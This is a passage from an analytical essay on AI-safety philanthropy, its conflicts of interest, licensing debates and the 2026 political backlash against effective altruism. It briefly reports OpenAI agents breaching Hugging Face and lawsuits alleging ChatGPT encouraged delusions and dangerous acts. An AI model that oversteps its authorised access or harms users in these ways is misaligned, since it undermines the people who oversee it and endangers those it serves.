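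As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
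|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about bias or misinformation. Only one of the seven estimates is negative. It just misses significance, and the effect disappeared in the larger Study 3. The only significant result is an increase. People in every group worried more about immediate harms to begin with.

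Google search data is consistent with this. Search interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" was higher after the burst of news about AI extinction risk in spring 2023 than before it. But interest in AI of every kind was rising then, so the data can't show what would have happened without that news.

These findings are weak evidence about legislators. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a committee that holds a hearing on one subject gives up the chance to hold it on another. The experiments also didn't test anything like a year with a funded specialist in the office, or a think tank that depends on one donor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly says that the findings weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set agendas and direct funding.

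### Whether AI ethics lost researchers or money

Besides funding existing experts, safety donors paid for career advice, student groups, research prizes and online communities, which could take an undergraduate from a reading group to a job at an AI company or a think tank. Venkatasubramanian called it a smart move to reach students early, because the views they form then last a long time. Open Philanthropy also gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $5.5 million in 2016 and another $11 million later. Roel Dobbe, who was a student at Berkeley in those years and now studies systems safety at Delft, says he avoids the term "AI safety" because it has become tainted.

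Published research doesn't clearly show that this recruitment drew researchers away from AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. From about 102,000 papers, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant ones. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

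That near-tie probably overstates the amount of ethics research relative to safety research. The sample includes two conferences devoted largely to ethics, with almost 1,500 papers between them before filtering, while the specialist security conference on the safety side had 130. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. On the other hand, many "safety" papers have little to do with extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), another analysis of the literature, found such a wide range of motives and topics in safety research that it disputes equating the field with existential risk.

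Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and just 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between them. The same pattern would be likely whether safety grew by recruiting its own people or by absorbing students who would otherwise have chosen ethics, so co-authorship data can't show which happened.

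The Ford Foundation gave more per year to both the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute just after existential risk became front-page news. Its grants to the League rose from $570,000 over five years, awarded in 2021, to $1.33 million over three years, awarded in August 2023. Its grants to the Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these awards can't rule out a slower decline in funding.

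It also isn't obvious why a decline would happen. Ethics groups rely mostly on other foundations, so Open Philanthropy's grants could hurt them only by changing those donors' minds or by helping grantees outbid ethics groups for staff. Without its AI programme, Open Philanthropy would more likely have spent the money on malaria nets or pandemic prevention than on algorithmic bias.

### What blocked rules on present harms

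The last part of the charge, that Congress used its one chance to regulate AI on existential risk, is the hardest to sustain. Congress passed no law about existential risk, and the licensing plan failed. Congress did pass a law on a present harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Broader rules on bias and privacy stalled, as did broad rules of every other kind.

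The states are a useful comparison because they faced the same public debate with much less attention from Open Philanthropy's network. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article calling for international regulation, criticizes other states' AI laws for mostly covering privacy, deepfakes, discrimination and transparency while ignoring extinction. New York has since adopted an AI safety law, but warnings of catastrophe did not stop states from legislating on present harms in those years.

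Opposition to regulating AI at all was a more obvious obstacle in Washington. The Trump administration called the requirements in Biden's order "unnecessarily burdensome". In his replacement order, Trump told the White House to revise a policy that required federal agencies to prove their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them, Fortune (2025) reported. Congress rejected his administration's later proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have applied equally to consumer protections and safety laws.

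Legislators may also neglect harms such as bias because they are enthusiastic about the growth AI could bring. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, and often discussed the risks only briefly and superficially.

### Why concern grew in 2026

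By 2026 fear of AI catastrophe had spread far beyond the people Open Philanthropy funded. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hostility to AI appeared to grow even as Trump officials attacked effective altruism for spreading fears of doom.

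Developments in AI that year also gave officials reason for this concern. Fortune reported in May that worry about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software, had led the Trump administration to consider overseeing advanced models before release. In July OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and bills in Congress followed. The administration despises effective altruism and had no wish to please the movement's donors, so its change of course is good evidence that events can produce such concern without them. Years of grants may still have affected which remedies officials had ready, such as testing models before release.

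Present harms stayed on the agenda throughout. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

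## Are the funders' ties to AI companies a conflict of interest?

Critics also ask who might profit from the grants. By 2023, people in Open Philanthropy's network had given money to, invested in or helped govern OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that new rules on advanced AI would affect most.

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on has another interest that could sway it, even if the person has no bad motive and makes no bad decision. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case even if she would have ruled fairly. The funders mostly defended their motives, which left much of the objection unanswered.

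### The ties in 2023 and what became of them

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is the source for most of the ties described below. The dates of Holden Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board come from Fortune (2025).

| Tie | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. | Karnofsky had left the board two years before Politico's article. |
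| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. | Moskovitz stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025. |
| Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. | He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. | He left the board in 2024. |
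| Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. | He now works at Anthropic himself. |
| Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. | He left the trust that December. |

The OpenAI grant is the weakest evidence of a financial conflict. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it was for safety work and was "not an equity investment", so Open Philanthropy had no shares that could rise in value. Moskovitz also fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

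Muehlhauser and Matheny had divided loyalties, but apparently no money at stake. Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. Matheny joined the trust that selects members of Anthropic's board, and according to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts. As a director of Anthropic, Muehlhauser had a duty to the company while also advising on grants to people who wanted to regulate it.

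Karnofsky's position was harder to defend. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, and in 2023 he was directing AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. His move to Anthropic ended that conflict at Open Philanthropy, but he still influences how outsiders judge the company. He led work on Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims. Coefficient Giving funds some of the groups that could do those reviews.

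### Stretton's and Skaggs's objections

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also shouldn't draft laws or educate lawmakers on topics where their funder could conceivably benefit.

A ban based on policy interests would exclude almost every sponsor with a cause. A civil liberties group, for example, couldn't pay for a fellow who worked on surveillance. A ban based on financial gain is easier to justify, and it might have applied to Horizon in 2023, because Moskovitz owned part of a company that the fellows' work could affect.

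Stretton went too far when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon's fellows didn't work for AI companies, though one had just left OpenAI, and most of their funding came from Facebook shares. His description fits the AAAS programme better, since it took money directly from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy and AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using a supposedly separate foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

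Moskovitz replied that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work" and that he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to make AI safer. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

Moskovitz's pledge is a good answer to the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since a donor can also want more money to give away, or want a company he helped to start to succeed. The replies also did little to meet Skaggs's request. Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names, but Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy. A senator looking for a fellow's link to Anthropic would have had to trace it from the fellow to Horizon, to Open Philanthropy,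 and to Moskovitz's investments.

The 2023 ties were therefore a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, and the people involved should have disclosed them more fully. There is no good evidence that any of these people pushed a policy to make money.

### Who would have needed a licence

The charge of regulatory capture, that rules are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, focused mainly on the licensing regime that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies". Levine disagreed, saying that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems.

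Raji and Levine assumed different things about who would need a licence. Suppose getting one costs $10 million in testing and legal work. That adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $50 million one. If both developers need a licence, Raji is right, because the smaller company bears the heavier burden. If only the developer of the $1 billion model needs one, Levine is right that the smaller company avoids the cost.

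But Levine's argument holds only while the smaller company stays small. A start-up that wants to overtake OpenAI has to build one of the most advanced models, and would then need a licence that its rivals already have. A licensing requirement could therefore put the leaders at a disadvantage against companies making modest products and still protect them from serious challengers. A fixed computing-power cut-off would also cover more companies each year as computing became cheaper.

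The senators' framework didn't fit Levine's description well. It would have required licences for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and for developers of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so even a small facial recognition company would have needed one. This supports Raji's fear about market power, but the proposal also dealt with one of the present harms she thought Congress would neglect.

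The AI companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's network had closer ties to Anthropic than to any other AI company, so its grantees' support for licensing is some evidence that they were not promoting Anthropic's interests.

Some supporters of licensing wanted it partly to limit the number of developers. Jeff Alstott of RAND wanted it to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Someone who fears catastrophe may want fewer companies building such systems, and so may a company that already builds them, so we can't infer a supporter's motive from the proposal alone. Congress never passed it, so we don't know which companies it would have helped.

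### From "too little regulation" to "too much"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the criticism of the same donors to argue against regulation. He said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on their spending. He had already accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

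Sacks's evidence for the effect on public opinion was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, Roytburg reported. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise technology, so the gap is weak evidence that donors changed public opinion. Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried among the funders, but his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed in 2022. FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic no longer provides money for the movement either. The stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune.

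Open Philanthropy replied that it believes technology has "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. It said AI also poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. This reply answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology but doesn't address whether its money changed public opinion.

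Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If so, most people had not been persuaded by the main message of the supposed propaganda. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because polls in 2026 found that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Adelstein's stronger point is that some rich people taking a risk seriously is no reason to dismiss it.

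The attacks became an official campaign in September 2026, after Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others called for slower AI development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of AI taking over were "a hoax".

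*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also says the administration casts effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini plausibly explains that attacking an unpopular movement is a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The administration feared that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

The 2023 critics feared that talk of extinction would crowd out rules on present harms, which would suit AI companies, whereas Sacks and Trump fear that such talk will lead to rules. Raji's evidence about the network's reach may help Sacks show that the donors were influential, but it is not evidence that AI needs less regulation.

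The same conflict-of-interest standard applies to the accusers. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so a rule against advising on policy that might benefit one's backers would raise questions about his own role.

### Journalists and advocacy groups

By 2026 critics were making the same charge about the press. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Such criticism has focused partly on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that places fellows in newsrooms. In October it pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, including grants to news organisations, according to Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

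Tarbell takes no corporate money from companies developing the most advanced AI and no personal donations from their employees. This policy guards against direct payment by Anthropic, but as with think tanks, a philanthropist can still affect which subjects journalists write about.

Tarbell publishes Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* discloses this and quotes criticism of Coefficient from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. She says Coefficient refuses to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Publishing this shows that Transformer has some independence from its main funder, though one article can't show how it treats Coefficient in general.

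Elmore's accusation and Crozier's could both be true. A funder could pay for warnings about AI and still avoid funding groups that want to shut down the companies its friends run. But Coefficient might also have declined to fund PauseAI US because it thought the group was ineffective, and Elmore's claim alone doesn't rule that out.

The safety movement has also become harder to treat as a front for Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the movement that helped to create it. When Anthropic went public on 19 November, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He would be unlikely to say that on the first day of trading if he were trying to raise the value of the shares.

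### How much Anthropic stock does Good Ventures hold?

The available figures don't show whether Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock, or how much. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which compiles the foundation's tax data, lists $7.94 billion in assets at the end of June 2024. That total isn't broken down by company, and it predates the transfer of the couple's stake in early 2025. Levine, speaking for the couple, declined to tell the New York Times which nonprofit had received the shares. Private foundations must list their stockholdings in their tax returns, so if Good Ventures received the shares, they should appear in its return for the year ending June 2025.

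The answer matters because the stake is now worth billions of dollars. Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the couple gave away more than $600 million in 2025. At that rate, even $2 billion of stock would pay for about three years of giving. Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna won't personally profit from a sale, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its budget rises and falls with Anthropic's value. The couple could settle much of the question by naming the nonprofit and saying how many shares it has kept.

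In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said that Coefficient shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation and doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Berger's denial is a fair description of where Coefficient's money has come from, because most of it came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

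It may not stay accurate. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer put those pledges at $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At the $1 trillion valuation that Nolan reports, the pledges would be worth roughly $100 billion, if the founders' stakes haven't shrunk much. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely destination for much of the new money.

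In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger predicted that well under half of the new money would follow the advice of organisations like his. He estimated that philanthropic assets tied to OpenAI and Anthropic totalled perhaps $400 billion, about half of it in the OpenAI Foundation, and thought donors might spend 10% a year. On those figures, Anthropic's donors would give about $20 billion a year. If they sent only a tenth of that through Coefficient, it would be $2 billion, as much as Coefficient expects to give in all of 2026.

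The bigger conflict of interest may be at groups that examine AI companies. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety work. Any group that relies on such gifts has a reason to avoid offending its donors. METR, which tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. The Next Web also points out that if AI shares crash, the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing it grew stronger.

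### Power without a bad motive

Even if nobody in this network had ever wanted to profit from AI, a few wealthy people would still have had far more say over AI policy than ordinary voters. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, debated this with Berger in July 2026 at an event held by Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps to fund.

Reich defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and argues that it deserves scrutiny because it is a form of power. Donors' good intentions, he says, don't guarantee that they use that power in a way that suits a democracy. He gives the example of Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said he has ideas about education too, but not the money to act on them.

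Berger sees a large gift as much like a small one, since in both cases a person is trying to improve the world according to their own values. He thinks asking donors to justify every gift to the public leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also argues that philanthropy can help those whom elections and markets neglect, such as farm animals and children who need a malaria vaccine, neither of whom can vote in American elections.

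Reich replied that freedom to give doesn't entitle anyone to tax breaks, perpetual foundations and limited accountability. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, donors who give shares after a company goes public can deduct the full market value and avoid tax on the gain. Several members of Congress have objected to this tax treatment, and Berger agrees that it favours the rich.

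His argument about neglected groups works less well for AI safety than for malaria, because an AI catastrophe would kill current voters as well as harm future generations, who can't vote. Donors may still be right that voters and politicians were slow to see the danger, and Berger says philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. That is a reason for donors to fund research and make their case, but it doesn't show that they should have a privileged role in writing the rules.

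Reich supports philanthropy and even recommends Coefficient to new donors. He wants philanthropists to pay for long-term experiments and then ask the public or its representatives to adopt the ones that work. The more they try to change public policy, he says, the greater the danger of rule by the rich. Grants for technical research fit his model well, but fellowships in Congress fit it less well because the donor who wants a law is also paying some of the people who advise legislators on whether to pass it.
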